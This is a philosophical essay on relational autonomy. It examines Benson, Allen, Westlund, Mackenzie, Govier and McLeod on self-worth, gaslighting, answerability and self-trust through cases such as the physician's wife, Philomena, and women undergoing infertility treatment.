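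Allen agrees that slavery typically does this kind of damage, and thinks this is a large part of what makes it evil. But he takes Benson to hold that no slave can be a free agent, and objects that some plainly were, such as the people who escaped along the Underground Railroad and Frederick Douglass when he turned on his master. These examples count against Oshana's claim that no slave is autonomous. They count less against Benson's 1994 condition, which Douglass meets because he evidently thought himself fit to act.

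### Allen's reply

Allen defends Christman's kind of test, which he calls the reflective acceptance approach. He first responds to the physician case by arguing that the husband's sincerity makes no difference. If the wife learned that the diagnosis was wrong, she would regret her withdrawal as much as Paula would regret hers. So she would not accept the process, and the second step of Benson's argument is false.

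Allen sees that this response, as it stands, applies to too many cases. Suppose a man takes his umbrella because rain is forecast, and the sun shines all day. He would have left the umbrella at home had he known the truth, but the forecaster has not deprived him of any liberty. If every decision based on false information were unfree, almost everyone would make unfree decisions every day. Allen therefore needs to explain how the man's case differs from that of the woman with the diagnosis.

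The difference, he argues, is that the man used his deliberative skills on bad information, while the wife could not properly use hers at all. She has suffered damage to what Allen, following Robert Yanal, calls primary self-esteem. The name is a little misleading, because Allen means the ability to evaluate one's own character, conduct and other abilities, which a person can have while thinking rather badly of herself.

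Allen thinks this ability generates the confidence that serious deliberation needs. The diagnosis made the wife reluctant to take a good look at herself, so she can no longer rebuild her confidence, and without it her other skills are of little use. If she learned all this, she would see that she had "given up on herself for no good reason", and she would reject the way her motive was formed. The man with the umbrella would find no such reason to reject his motive, because he applied working skills to the best information he had. An employee whose boss criticises her unfairly is more like him. She may lose confidence for a week, but she can look at her work again and recover.

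The amended test depends on what a person would accept if she knew the relevant facts about how her deliberative skills had been working. It still doesn't rule out any preference by its content. Allen says that even a life of servitude can be free if the person reflectively accepts it as a calling, and gives Jesus and his followers as examples. He considers this an advantage because we would otherwise have to treat such people as no freer than prisoners.

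### Flattery and true faults

Allen applies the same explanation to flattery, which Benson did not discuss. A supervisor who needs a menial task done picks an employee who lacks confidence and regularly tells her that no one else in the department can do it right. As long as she can still revise her picture of herself, she acts freely. But she may come to depend on the praise so much that she cannot examine the part of that picture the praise created. She first loses the desire to rethink it, and later the ability weakens from lack of use and she becomes smug. The explanation doesn't require the flatterer to be human, so a chatbot could presumably do the same damage.

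Allen's account explains flattery better than Benson's does, though Allen does not claim this advantage. The flattered employee does not lack self-worth. She feels entirely fit to act and would happily answer for her work to anyone who asked. Benson's condition therefore cannot explain what is wrong with her, but an impaired ability to judge herself can.

But it is less clear that she has lost autonomy. We can apply Benson's own method by removing the manipulation. Suppose her praise came instead from loving parents who sincerely overrated her, and she grew up vain and resistant to criticism. People would say she has a false idea of herself, but few would say she doesn't govern her own life. Perhaps the employee seems unfree mainly because her supervisor is using her.

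Allen's last example involves no falsehood. Someone can damage a woman's ability to evaluate herself by constantly reminding her of faults she really has and admits to, such as laziness, and suggesting that they can't be fixed. After enough of this she stops examining herself, because she expects to find only the same faults and can't do anything about them.

This description of a certain kind of unhappy marriage is persuasive, but it changes Allen's argument. He first said that the physician's wife would reject her withdrawal once she knew the truth about the diagnosis, but this woman already knows the truth about her faults. If she would reject the process, it must be because of what it did to her, whether or not anyone misinformed her. Metz (2025) likewise tries to explain the harm of what he calls "unlearning agency" in cults and abusive relationships without assuming that what the cult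 teaches is false. It seems right that a person can lose the ability to direct her life while believing mostly true things. But then Allen has to show that the physician's wife has lost an ability, which Benson denies.

### Does she lose her skills or only her trust in them?

In correspondence that Allen reports, Benson replied that the wife in his case keeps her deliberative skills and has only stopped trusting herself to use them competently. So if she were told how those skills had been working, she would find that they had been in good order all along, with no impairment that gave her reason to reject the process.

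Allen replies that skills a person won't use are worth little to her. The wife can still look after her personal needs. But there are many socially important decisions she is no longer willing to make, such as whom to see, and she has lost the means of recovering her confidence. He concludes that she is "incapable" of using her skills except in trivial matters.

The reply moves from what she is unwilling to do to what she is incapable of doing, which is different. Suppose a good driver has a bad crash and can't bring herself to drive again. In one sense she can still drive, since she has forgotten nothing and would manage well if she had to take a child to hospital. In another sense she can't, because her fear stops her every time she tries. Benson has the first sense in mind and Allen the second. Both descriptions of the wife may be true, so the exchange doesn't settle whether she has an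 impairment.

A case in which she does use her skills would be more revealing. Suppose the wife's sister has asked her for a large loan. Several nights in a row, the wife writes down in her diary the reasons for and against lending the money. She notices when she is being unfair to her sister, checks the figures and reaches a sensible decision. Then she asks her husband to decide, because his colleagues have told her that patients like her often feel most lucid when they are most confused.

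This woman deliberates well about something important. She also evaluates her own conduct, which is the ability Allen says gaslighting destroys. She distrusts her conclusion on the basis of the best medical information available, just as the man took his umbrella on the basis of the best available forecast. Allen's account therefore seems to imply that the woman acts freely when she leaves the decision to her husband.

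That is hard to accept, because although she still makes judgements, they never affect what happens to her money. Allen might insist that she cannot really evaluate herself if she ignores the evidence of her competence in the diary, but she hasn't ignored it. Her doctors have given her an explanation of it that a competent person would take seriously. So if she lacks autonomy, the reason seems to be the one Benson gave.

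Benson's condition has to exclude the wife in the diary without excluding everyone who doubts her own competence and takes advice. A woman who hands her tax return to an accountant because she is bad at arithmetic still thinks herself fit to decide who should do her taxes and to complain if he does them badly. The wife has given up the authority to make those judgments too.

### Has Allen avoided a self-worth condition?

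Allen mostly keeps Benson's self-worth condition but gives it a different role. He accepts that the sense of being worthy to act is part of self-confidence and is "required to exercise one's practical reasoning skills". He also says that a person must realise she is a skilful deliberator before she will be willing to deliberate. So a woman with no sense of her own worth fails his test as well as Benson's, but they disagree about why. Benson makes self-worth constitutive of autonomy, while Allen gives it the causal role that Govier gives self-trust.

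Moving the condition lets Allen keep the idea that a person is free when she would accept how her motives arose, without adding anything to it. It also lets him explain why damage to self-worth matters more than other misfortunes, since it affects the faculty a person would use to recover from them. He is probably right about the mechanism in many real cases, because people who have lost confidence in themselves often think less, and less well.

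But Allen has to add to Christman's test to get this result. The wife must now imagine knowing certain facts as well as attending to the process, including facts that no doctor of her time could have told her. The more of these facts the test supplies, the less it depends on her own point of view. Allen also has to choose which facts to supply, since the test gives the wife the truth about her diagnosis but doesn't give the man with the umbrella the truth about the weather. The reason for treating them differently is that a person's view of her own competence has a special role in self-government, which is what Benson was trying to show.

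The amended test also won't help with every kind of oppression. The eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about her looks has not been told anything false about her reasoning. She could know exactly how well she deliberates and still believe that her worth depends on her hair.

### Doubting what one saw and doubting one's right to complain

Benson and Allen both treat gaslighting as an attack on a person's confidence in her mind, but more recent philosophers have noticed that it can take another form. Daventry, in *Seeing Oneself as a Source of Reasons* (2022), discusses an example from Kate Abramson. A senior academic slaps a junior colleague on the behind as he walks past the department's front desk. When she reports it, one colleague tells her to have some sympathy because he is just an old guy, and another tells her not to be so sensitive.

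She comes to doubt that she has anything to complain about, although nobody denies that he slapped her and she doesn't doubt her memory of it. Daventry credits the philosopher Kate Manne with the point that gaslighting often has this moral side as well as an epistemic one, which concerns what a person knows or can reasonably believe. In *Colloquium*, the abstract of a talk, Manne describes how other people can make a woman stop even asking whether a man abused her. They treat her asking as a symptom of paranoia or a sign of bad character, such as ingratitude or self-pity. Phrases like "playing the victim" help them do this by making it shameful for her to say that anyone has wronged her.

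Daventry's own proposal, which covers both forms, is that a gaslit person falsely believes she is not a source of reasons in some part of her life. Paula stops treating her memory as a reason to believe that she put the brooch in her bag. The junior academic stops treating her discomfort as a reason for anyone, herself included, to do anything about the slap. According to Daventry, such people lack autonomy to some degree because they can be moved only by reasons that come from elsewhere, such as another person's wishes.

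Daventry thinks that Paula keeps her moral standing in her own eyes. She would never let Gregory simply take her jewels, which is why he needs the elaborate trick. Bagnoli, however, thinks Gregory's manipulation of the evidence eventually makes Paula lose her self-respect, by which Bagnoli means the consciousness that one is entitled to make claims on others as their equal. She compares Paula with someone robbed at gunpoint, who can go on believing that the robber has no right to her money, whereas Paula comes to believe that Gregory is right to supervise her. Daventry is right about the start of the film, but Bagnoli seems to describe its end better. Losing trust in one's memory may be a step towards losing the sense that one is entitled to object.

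Self-doubt and a lack of self-respect can also occur separately. Bagnoli notes that a person who doubts her judgement about some issue need not lack self-respect, since changing one's mind in response to contrary evidence is part of being rational. Daventry tells the true story of Jane Mickelson, who went to visit a man she hardly knew while she was at college. He took her to a party that turned out to be their wedding reception, because he had told his family that they were married. Mickelson had grown up with a violent and fragile father and stepmother, and had learned to put other people's comfort first. She played along for most of the weekend, although telling his family the truth would have ended it. She later said, "I wasn't me and yet I was", but she had known perfectly well that she was not his wife.

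Benson's condition fits these cases less neatly than it fits the physician's wife. Daventry objects that gaslit people often hold themselves excessively answerable. Paula accepts the blame for stealing the watch, and the junior academic thinks she has a duty not to report her colleague. Benson has a good reply about Paula, who feels liable to blame but doesn't regard herself as competent to answer it. She has nothing to say in her own defence because she no longer believes what she remembers. The reply works less well for the academic, who could fluently explain her decision by saying that the man is old and that she owes him some sympathy. She regards herself as competent to answer for what she does, but she no longer believes that her answer should take her own interests into account.

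The moral cases are a bigger problem for Allen. The academic's deliberative skills are working, and if anything she examines her own conduct too much. Learning all the facts about how she had been reasoning would not change her mind. She would have to learn that he had wronged her and that her discomfort matters as much as his, which are moral truths. If Allen adds moral truths to the information in his test, the test will begin to resemble the strong substantive accounts that procedural theorists wanted to avoid.

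Identifying this kind of damage in a real person has its own danger. Bagnoli's second example is Stephen Frears's film *Philomena* (2013), in which an unmarried Catholic girl has a baby in a convent. The nuns treat her as a shameful sinner until she believes she is unfit to be a mother, and they induce her to give up her son for adoption. As an old woman she looks for him and forgives the nuns. The journalist who helps her can't accept this. He suspects that after many years of people overruling her, her forgiveness reflects their judgement rather than her own.

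Bagnoli thinks the journalist's suspicion is plausible, but she adds that Philomena has held the same faith all her life, and that disputing the terms in which she understands it may fail to respect her as autonomous. Even well-meaning helpers tend to second-guess people who have suffered gaslighting. If the journalist decides that Philomena cannot speak for herself, he will treat her somewhat as the housemaid treated Paula.

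## Must an autonomous person think she can answer to others?

The wife with the diary has lost her sense of worthiness to act, which Benson defines partly by the demands others might make. So an autonomous person must be confident that she will choose well and must also think she could explain her choice to anyone with a fair claim to an explanation.

Suppose Ruth leaves a convent after twelve years. She thinks the other nuns may fairly ask why she broke her vows, and that her parents may ask how she means to live. She doesn't think the neighbours have any business asking. Benson's condition requires Ruth to think herself fit to answer the questions she considers fair, but not the others. She doesn't need to have answers prepared, and the condition applies even if nobody ever asks.

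Nobody has to accept her answer, either. Her parents may call it selfish and the whole village may stop speaking to her, but she meets the condition as long as she still thinks she can speak for what she did. Her cousin doesn't meet it, even though everyone admires her, if she honestly feels that her mother should be the one to explain why she married so young.

Autonomy is therefore social on Benson's account, but only in a limited way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the account as constitutively relational, because relations with other people are part of the definition of self-worth as well as a cause of it. But the definition includes other people only as those who might ask a person to account for herself. A prisoner in solitary confinement could meet Benson's condition, provided he still thought he could account for himself to anyone entitled to ask. Oshana's condition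 is harder to meet, since it depends on how much power a person actually has over her life.

### Claiming the authority to speak

The main title of Benson's 2000 chapter on self-worth and responsibility, "Feeling Crazy", roughly describes how the physician's wife feels. This feeling bears on responsibility because people hold one another responsible by asking for reasons, and a woman who feels crazy no longer thinks she can give them.

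In *Taking Ownership*, first published in 2005, Benson (2009) asks how an action can be a person's own in a stronger sense than being intentional. Frankfurt had described people who act intentionally but not autonomously as passive bystanders to the forces that move them. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Benson's initial answer is that a person acts autonomously when she takes ownership of what she does, or at least can do so unimpeded and regularly does. She takes ownership by treating herself as answerable for her conduct and claiming the authority to speak for herself.

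A person can be competent to speak for herself without believing she has the authority to do so. A junior lawyer may know a case better than the senior partner and still feel that only the partner should speak in court. Similarly, some people know their own reasons well but think that a husband or a priest is the proper person to say what they will do and why.

Benson's view of ownership also allows people to own choices they are ambivalent about. Suppose Daniel turns down a job abroad to look after his father, and part of him resents it. He doesn't identify wholeheartedly with his choice, so on Frankfurt's account his autonomy is in doubt. But if his brother asks, Daniel can say that he made the decision, explain why, and admit that he isn't sure it was right. On Benson's account, that may be enough to make the decision his own. This is an advantage for a theory of oppression, because people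 who belong to several disadvantaged groups often have conflicting loyalties.

### Westlund's two women

Westlund agrees that autonomy involves answering to others, but she describes this as a disposition to hold oneself answerable to critics with a different point of view for the commitments that guide one's actions. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is prepared to listen to critics and respond, even though their arguments don't convince her, and the other isn't. On Westlund's view, only the first is autonomous.

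Westlund thinks that someone who can't be drawn into a conversation about her reasons for a commitment may be in its grip. Suppose a deeply deferential wife is asked why she does whatever her husband wants. She says that he knows best. When she is asked why she believes that, she repeats what he has told her about men and women. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, explains that such a woman hears every challenge as meant for someone else and sees herself as the go-between.

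Westlund expects people to answer only legitimate challenges, not to justify themselves to anyone at any time, and the critic may be imaginary. Christman, commenting on her work in a 2011 symposium, thought this weakened her claim that autonomy is social. If people should answer critics to make sure they have good reasons, a machine programmed to ask the right questions would do just as well. Answerability would then be a skill in assessing reasons, and other people would matter only if they were needed to develop it.

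Westlund replied that the deeply deferential wife may have this skill. She may be quite able to follow an objection and construct an argument, but she doesn't expect herself to. An answerable woman feels that she owes a suitable reply to a legitimate question, and this sense of obligation is what makes the disposition social. It isn't clear that she could owe Christman's machine a reply, though its questions might prepare her to answer the people to whom she does owe one.

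Stoljar raised a different difficulty in the same symposium. Both fundamentalist women regard their religion as essential to who they are, so the difference between them can't be that one has a more authentic self. Westlund accepted this, and now thinks that a person can have authenticity or autonomy without the other. Stoljar also asked about women whom nobody challenges. A girl who is kept out of school may never hear anyone question what her elders teach her, so she has little chance to acquire the disposition to defend her beliefs, let alone become good at it.

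Westlund answers that a woman who would respond to a challenge differs in an important way from one who would not, even if no challenge ever comes. Most of us have some values that nobody has questioned, and this alone doesn't show that we hold them without autonomy. This answer seems right about a woman who is disposed to respond but never has to. But it doesn't help the girl who never acquired that disposition, and for people like her Westlund's condition may be more demanding than a test of private reflection.

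### Confidence and humility

In *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, Benson (2011) supports Westlund's general approach but notes that their conditions for autonomy differ. A person can think herself competent and worthy to answer without being disposed to hold herself fully answerable.

In his contribution to the symposium, James Rocha used the example of Clayton Bigsby, a blind white supremacist in a Dave Chappelle comedy sketch who doesn't know that he is black. Bigsby has written many books defending his views. Rocha argued that Westlund would have to count him as autonomous even after he learns that he is black, since he could still defend what he believes. Westlund disagreed. She thinks answerability requires the humility to consider that one might be wrong, and Bigsby is too sure of his arguments to do that. Benson's condition requires only that Bigsby think himself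 fit to answer, which he surely does.

A woman could also fail in the opposite way, by feeling that she owes everyone an explanation but being convinced that nothing she could say would be good enough. She is open to criticism, perhaps too open, but lacks the confidence that Benson requires. Westlund grants that a severe lack of confidence can also undermine autonomy, so the two accounts are closer in practice than their definitions suggest.

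### Is answerability a neutral requirement?

Westlund calls her account formal, meaning content-neutral. On her account, an autonomous person may be committed to anything, including her own subordination, if she holds herself answerable for it. Benson objected that the account is not free of normative commitments. To hold oneself answerable is to apply a standard to oneself, and people disagree about when that standard applies and what it demands. Westlund also needs some norm for telling legitimate challenges from illegitimate ones. Finally, Benson thinks a person must regard herself as competent and worthy to answer before she can hold herself answerable, and this is his own weakly substantive condition.

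Benson doesn't think these commitments are a defect, but he, Westlund and Christman all want to avoid perfectionism, which here means building a contested ideal of the good life into the definition of autonomy. Benson says his condition avoids it because it doesn't require people to have a liberal or egalitarian view of their worth. A duke might think himself fit to answer for his conduct because he is a duke, and a nun might think herself fit because God made her.

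Westlund replied that a person can be answerable without believing in answerability. Some people reject the idea that they owe anyone an explanation. Their autonomy depends on whether they hold themselves answerable for that conviction. She points out that theories of reflective endorsement similarly require people to endorse their motives on reflection, but not to endorse the theory.

A monk might think it is proud to justify oneself. If a novice sincerely asks why he won't justify himself, and he is willing to explain, he holds himself answerable for his silence. If nobody could ever get him to explain it, even in his own mind, Westlund must say that he lacks autonomy, however calm and settled his life is. Her account doesn't require the monk to accept any theory, so her reply succeeds to that extent. But it still favours a practice of giving reasons that his way of life discourages, and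 Benson seems right to call this a normative commitment.

Westlund has come to doubt that there is a strong distinction between formal and weakly substantive accounts, because severe enough self-doubt could disable the competences that almost any formal account requires. But she doesn't accept that a person must first have a separate belief in her own worth. A wife may think that her interests matter less than her husband's and still be ready to defend that opinion as her own. Westlund considers holding oneself answerable to be itself a form of self-respect.

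### Does anyone have to listen?

Catriona Mackenzie's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is close to Benson's. She holds that a self-governing person must regard herself as a legitimate source of authority over her decisions, able and authorised to speak for herself. But she adds that people can sustain this attitude only in "relations of intersubjective recognition", which roughly means among others who treat them as having that authority.

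Recognition does not require approval. A judge can disbelieve a witness while recognising her right to testify. Ruth's father could tell her that she was wrong to leave the convent and still treat the decision as hers. He would fail to recognise her authority if he ignored her explanation and telephoned the abbess to ask what was wrong with Ruth.

Mackenzie's addition is plausible as a claim about causes, since few people can keep trusting their own judgment when everyone around them ignores it. It is less plausible that recognition is part of autonomy itself. A dissident might have one friend in a town where everyone else treats her as mad. If the friend dies and the dissident's view of herself doesn't change, it would be strange to say that she stopped governing herself that day.

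Theorists also disagree about how much a person's circumstances matter when she endorses them. Oshana describes a woman under the Taliban who is not allowed to support herself, has no legal custody of her children, and can travel only with permission. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* notes that Oshana and Westlund disagree about whether this woman can be autonomous. Oshana argues that she can't, even if she accepts this life, because she doesn't control it. Westlund thinks she may be autonomous if she holds herself answerable for accepting it. In *Answerability*, Stoljar argues against Westlund that answerability may be sufficient for moral responsibility but not for autonomy.

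In later work Mackenzie divided autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination concerns a person's opportunities to make and carry out important decisions, and self-governance concerns her skills in doing so. Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as having the authority to be self-determining and self-governing, and answerability is part of this dimension. The Taliban woman could have self-authorisation but very little self-determination, so Oshana and Westlund may each be right about part of her situation. Mackenzie's division doesn't settle whether the woman is autonomous overall, because that depends on how much of each dimension a person needs.

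### Friedrich the hermit

Allen denies that a free person must think she can explain herself to others. His example is Friedrich, who comes to believe that he is a hopeless misfit, unworthy of any company, and becomes a hermit. Friedrich doesn't think he could make anyone understand his decision, but he is carrying out an earlier resolution to withdraw if the people around him became intolerable. He can still measure his character and conduct against his own ideals. Allen thinks that Friedrich, unlike the physician's wife, can answer his own questions about himself, and that this is enough to make him free.

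The old resolution doesn't prove much by itself. Stoljar recounts Westlund's discussion of someone who adopts an exercise regime because she is depressed about her weight. She might follow it faithfully for years, but Westlund thinks we could still attribute her behavior to the depression. Friedrich seems free because he can still examine himself by standards he accepts.

Benson could reply that Friedrich meets his condition, which requires him to think that he is competent to answer, not that he would convince anyone. A composer may be able to explain why his symphony has no melody while expecting the audience to walk out. If Friedrich believes that his reasons are good and that other people are too conventional to see it, he doesn't doubt his competence. He may also think that a man who lives quietly in a hut owes nobody an explanation. Even if he feels unfit for company, he may still think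 himself competent to decide where to live.

But Friedrich might not be so sure of himself. Suppose his sister has to look after their mother alone, and he thinks she may fairly ask why he left. He also thinks that nothing a man like him could say would count as an answer, even if she were patient and wise. In his hut he keeps a notebook where he criticises his temper and his laziness, and on good days admits that he has lived up to his ideals. This Friedrich fails Benson's condition, because he doesn't think he is competent to answer a demand he considers fair. Yet he acts on the conclusions he reaches in his notebook, unlike the wife with the diary, who let her husband make the decision.

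Benson might say that Friedrich is answering to an imagined critic when he writes, and Westlund allows for such critics. But if a man's questions to himself are enough, then Christman's worry returns, and little remains of the claim that autonomy is social. Benson could instead insist that Friedrich lacks full autonomy because he has given up his standing with someone he believes he owes an answer. But that loss seems to affect his relationship with his sister more than his control over his own life. I think the example shows that a person can believe she is fit to decide without believing she is fit to explain, and that autonomy depends more on the first belief.

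### How a manipulator can use a person's openness

Friedrich's solitude at least protects him from bad advice. Someone who holds herself answerable has to take her critics seriously, and some of them may want to exploit her. In *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy*, Hinchman and Westlund (2023) discuss a case from the philosopher Mirja Pérez de Calleja about young people whom ISIS propagandists radicalised online. These recruits appeared to hold themselves answerable. They listened and tried to respond when strangers challenged their beliefs, which is how the recruiters drew them in. Their conversion involved much giving and asking for reasons, but afterwards their families, their therapists and even some of the converts thought it looked far from autonomous.

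A person who trusts the wrong critic has sometimes ignored warning signs in plain view, and sometimes there were no signs to notice. Hinchman and Westlund think that something worse happened to the recruits, because the recruiters damaged their ability to tell what counts as a warning sign. The sociologist Dounia Bouzar observes that such recruiters typically spread conspiracy theories so that their targets stop trusting relatives, friends and people in authority. By the end, the convert trusts only the people manipulating her. Pérez de Calleja blames the intense fear and anxiety that recruiters cultivate, but Hinchman and Westlund think that these emotions do their harm by impairing the capacity for reasonable trust.

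Hinchman and Westlund recommend trusting a critic by default and stopping when evidence appears that she is untrustworthy. A critic's disagreement is not such evidence by itself. They reject the seemingly safer policy of demanding proof of trustworthiness before listening, because a person would have to assess the proof by her own judgement, which the critic is supposed to help correct. A trustworthy critic also discloses facts that might raise doubts about her advice. For example, if a friend urges Ruth to return to the convent and the friend's brother manages its finances, a trustworthy friend would mention this before Ruth discovers it and explain why it hasn't influenced her advice.

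This is a substantial addition to Westlund's earlier account. A willingness to respond to critics can't be sufficient for autonomy if the recruits had it and lost their autonomy by acting on it. People also need to judge reasonably well whom to trust, and whether they keep that ability depends partly on how others treat them. Trusting by default seems risky when the critic is a stranger online, who can hide signs of bad faith fairly easily. Hinchman and Westlund could answer that a sensible person counts a stranger's secrecy, or his attempts to separate her from her family, as evidence against him. But that would do little to help someone who can no longer recognise such evidence.

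The physician's wife is a harder case for Hinchman and Westlund, because her husband isn't exploiting her. He sincerely believes the diagnosis, and he would probably be glad to explain why she should trust him. She has no evidence of bad faith. Her trust in him is reasonable, at least at first, but it leads her to stop trusting herself. Hinchman and Westlund say that autonomy requires a person to divide her trust appropriately between herself and others. To apply this to the wife, they would need to say how much she should have trusted her own judgement when the best medical opinion of her day was against it.

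## What is self-trust, and why would autonomy need it?

Benson thinks the physician's wife loses her autonomy because she no longer feels worthy to act. Govier and McLeod would say she no longer trusts herself. A person can be right or wrong to trust herself, and can trust herself too much or too little, so a theory of self-trust has to explain how much self-trust autonomy needs and what kind.

### Relying on one's own conclusions

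In *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem* (1993), Govier argued that autonomy and self-respect both require self-trust. For Govier, a person who trusts herself has a positive sense of her own motives and competence, is willing to depend on herself, and accepts that she may let herself down.

Suppose Marta, a teacher, is thinking of opening a bakery. She considers her savings and what she would miss about the school, and concludes that she should go ahead. Her reflection gives her control over her life only if she relies on its result. She lacks that control if she drops the plan as soon as her brother laughs at it, because she assumes that anybody's opinion must be better than hers. To keep relying on her conclusion when people criticise it, she needs some sense that she is competent to judge and that her judgement is worth something.

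She can still listen to her critics. If the bank manager points out that the rent is too high, she can change her mind for that reason, but she still relies on her own assessment of what he said. Govier holds that self-trust is compatible with trusting other people.

McLeod quotes Govier's warning about a person who lacks this reliance: "With the self in default, something else would take over." Govier suggests this could be a parent, a husband or a charismatic leader.

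Govier supported her view with evidence about survivors of rape and incest. According to McLeod, Govier cites a small study, Doris Brothers's 1982 doctoral dissertation, which found that the survivors had the most trouble trusting themselves. A woman who was attacked by someone she trusted has reason to wonder whether she can tell whom to trust. She may also doubt that she knows what signals her behaviour sends, or that she could cope with another crisis. Many survivors blame themselves, sometimes because the abuser encouraged it. Self-blame can also give a woman a feeling of control, because if she believes she caused the attack, she can believe that behaving differently will prevent another.

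This is good evidence that violence can destroy self-trust, but weaker evidence that autonomy requires it, because a survivor might doubt every decision she makes and still make it. A woman who goes to the police while wondering whether anyone, including herself, should believe her seems to be governing herself well. The case that autonomy requires self-trust rests mainly on the argument about reflection.

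That argument may make Govier's account procedural after all. She requires self-trust because reflection is useless without it, and Christman could accept this without changing his theory much. He could say that a person who never relies on the results of her reflection has not completed the procedure. Marta could trust her judgement completely and still conclude that she ought to give up work and serve her husband.

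The sense of worth is the part of Govier's condition that looks substantive. A person can rely on her kitchen scales without thinking that they have any worth, so perhaps Marta could rely on her judgement in the same way, because it has usually been right. Govier could reply that the cases differ, because criticism of people often takes the form of contempt, and a good record may not be enough to protect a person from it. This is plausible, but it makes a sense of worth a cause of autonomy, something that helps people keep relying on their judgement, rather than a part of autonomy.

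### How can a person trust herself?

McLeod developed a fuller theory in her 1999 thesis and published a book with the same title in 2002. She begins the thesis by questioning whether self-trust makes sense at all, since trust normally involves two people.

To answer it, McLeod borrows an idea from the philosopher Mark Johnson. He thinks people understand most concepts through clear cases, or prototypes, rather than through a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. When some people hear "bird" they think of a robin, while a New Zealander may think of a kiwi, and they recognise unfamiliar birds by their likeness to familiar ones. McLeod's clear cases of trust are a child trusting her father, two lovers trusting each other, and a patient trusting his doctor. Self-trust lacks the second person but resembles these cases in other ways, so she thinks it reasonable to use the same word.

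In all three cases, one person is optimistic that another is competent and will have the right sort of motive. The philosopher Annette Baier took this motive to be goodwill. McLeod takes it to be moral integrity, both when we trust other people and when we trust ourselves. Moral integrity means acting on one's moral commitments and taking responsibility when one fails to do so.

McLeod's thesis distinguishes self-trust from attitudes that resemble it, using the story of Sheila, who had a miscarriage at eleven weeks. Sheila had assumed she would "sail through" her pregnancy. It had never occurred to her that anything could go wrong, so she was shocked when it did. McLeod calls this attitude confidence. Sheila had also trusted herself to behave responsibly. She went hiking in the mountains shortly before the miscarriage, but walked more slowly than usual and carried less. Afterwards she decided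 she must have overstrained herself and felt terrible guilt, although McLeod says the hike is highly unlikely to have been the cause.

McLeod expects someone who thinks she has broken her own trust to feel guilt or shame. But she doesn't treat guilt as proof that the trust was there. A smoker who resolves on New Year's Eve to quit, hoping but not seriously expecting to succeed, may still feel guilty about her next cigarette. People also feel guilty about breaking rules they have absorbed from others but don't really accept.

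McLeod thinks trust is an emotional attitude that shows in what a person notices and how she behaves, and that it need not match her beliefs. McLeod describes a student who does well and knows it, but who speaks hesitantly in class and apologises for her essays. This student distrusts her academic ability without believing she lacks it. If McLeod is right, showing the student her marks may not help much.

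### Where distrust can strike

McLeod treats trust and distrust as contraries, so a person cannot have both towards the same thing but can have neither, just as water can be neither hot nor cold. Removing someone's self-distrust is therefore not enough to give her self-trust. She might be indifferent to whether she can live by her own values, and McLeod thinks such a person would lack the will to be autonomous, since she wouldn't care if somebody else's values guided her choices.

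This seems right about people who really don't care. But plenty of capable people never think about their own reliability. A farmer may decide every spring what to plant without any feeling about himself as a decision-maker. McLeod can still say that he trusts himself, because she allows for unconscious trust. People seldom make a conscious effort to trust old friends, and the farmer may trust himself in the same way.

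A person can distrust her ability to choose well, her ability to act on her choices, or her judgement about which values and desires should guide them. McLeod's cases are more complicated than this division suggests.

Anna had a positive pregnancy test at six weeks and began to miscarry the next day. Her partner was loving and concerned, but she found it hard to express how bad she felt. She knew nobody else who had miscarried, and she told herself that "it was only six weeks" and that perhaps she shouldn't be so upset. McLeod explains her confusion with the philosopher Sue Campbell's theory that people usually cannot be certain what they feel until others recognise the feeling. Women who miscarry often hear that it was a blessing in disguise, or sense that others expect them to get over it quickly, so their grief goes unrecognised. Anna came to distrust her ability to understand and express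 her own emotions, though perhaps only about the miscarriage.

McLeod introduces Anna to show what self-distrust is before turning to autonomy, but Anna's doubts could also affect a decision. If she had to decide whether to try for another baby soon, it would matter whether she was grieving for a child, angry at the people around her, or suffering from a sudden hormonal change. If she couldn't tell which it was, she would find it hard to judge how much weight to give her feelings.

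Lee, a nurse and counsellor, was having treatment for infertility. Because of a past trauma, she had asked how many people would be in the operating room for one procedure, and the physician had told her three. She counted eight, some laughing as they cleaned instruments, while she lay with her legs in stirrups and her lower body exposed. She looked to the physician for help, but he defended the staff. In the end she begged the anaesthetist to knock her out. She later wrote to the physician that she wished she had got up and left.

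McLeod points out that nobody forced Lee to stay, and says that Lee could not trust herself to act in a way that preserved her autonomy and dignity. But staff had already labelled Lee "a problem", and she worried that they might abandon her. She may therefore have stayed because she judged, perhaps correctly, that she would lose the treatment if she walked out. If so, the physician still wronged her by breaking his word, but a lack of self-trust doesn't explain why she stayed. Lee's later wish that she had left gives some support to McLeod. So does her account of losing her sense of who she was and what she needed, which sounds like more than reluctantly accepting bad terms to keep the treatment.

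Lois was undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) when the clinic cancelled one attempt because she had ovulated before anyone could collect her eggs. She cried all the way home and decided never to go back. About two days later she thought, "okay, let's go back in". McLeod suggests that Lois could not trust herself to act on her decision to stop, because stopping would make her childlessness look like a choice, and people often consider women who choose it selfish. McLeod also suggests that Lois may have distrusted her judgement about which of her desires should guide her.

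These are different problems, and the short interview passage that McLeod quotes doesn't show that Lois had either of them. She may have been miserable on the day, felt better afterwards, and decided that she still wanted a child. Constance Perry, who reviewed McLeod's 2002 book favourably, complained that it almost always portrays assisted reproduction as harmful to women, and that this bias leads to a few errors of reasoning. Lois's case, as the thesis presents it, is open to the same complaint, because her change of mind about IVF needs a special explanation only if one already thinks that her first decision was more her own than her second.

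### Can sapping someone's confidence be a form of coercion?

Most theories of autonomy treat coercion as an obstacle, but they usually focus on explicit threats. McLeod thinks that undermining a person's appreciation of her own competence is often coercion too. She uses the philosopher Richmond Campbell's definition, on which one person coerces another by manipulating her circumstances so that she has fewer options and the best one left is what he wants her to do, not what she would have chosen before.

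Suppose a man persuades his wife that she is hopeless with money, hoping she will hand the accounts over to him. She used to manage them with confidence, but now handing them over is the best she can do. McLeod would say that he has coerced her. It seems fair to say that she has lost an option, although one could object that the accounts are still there for her to manage. She can no longer manage them with confidence, just as a singer who has lost her nerve can no longer perform calmly, even if the theatre is open to her.

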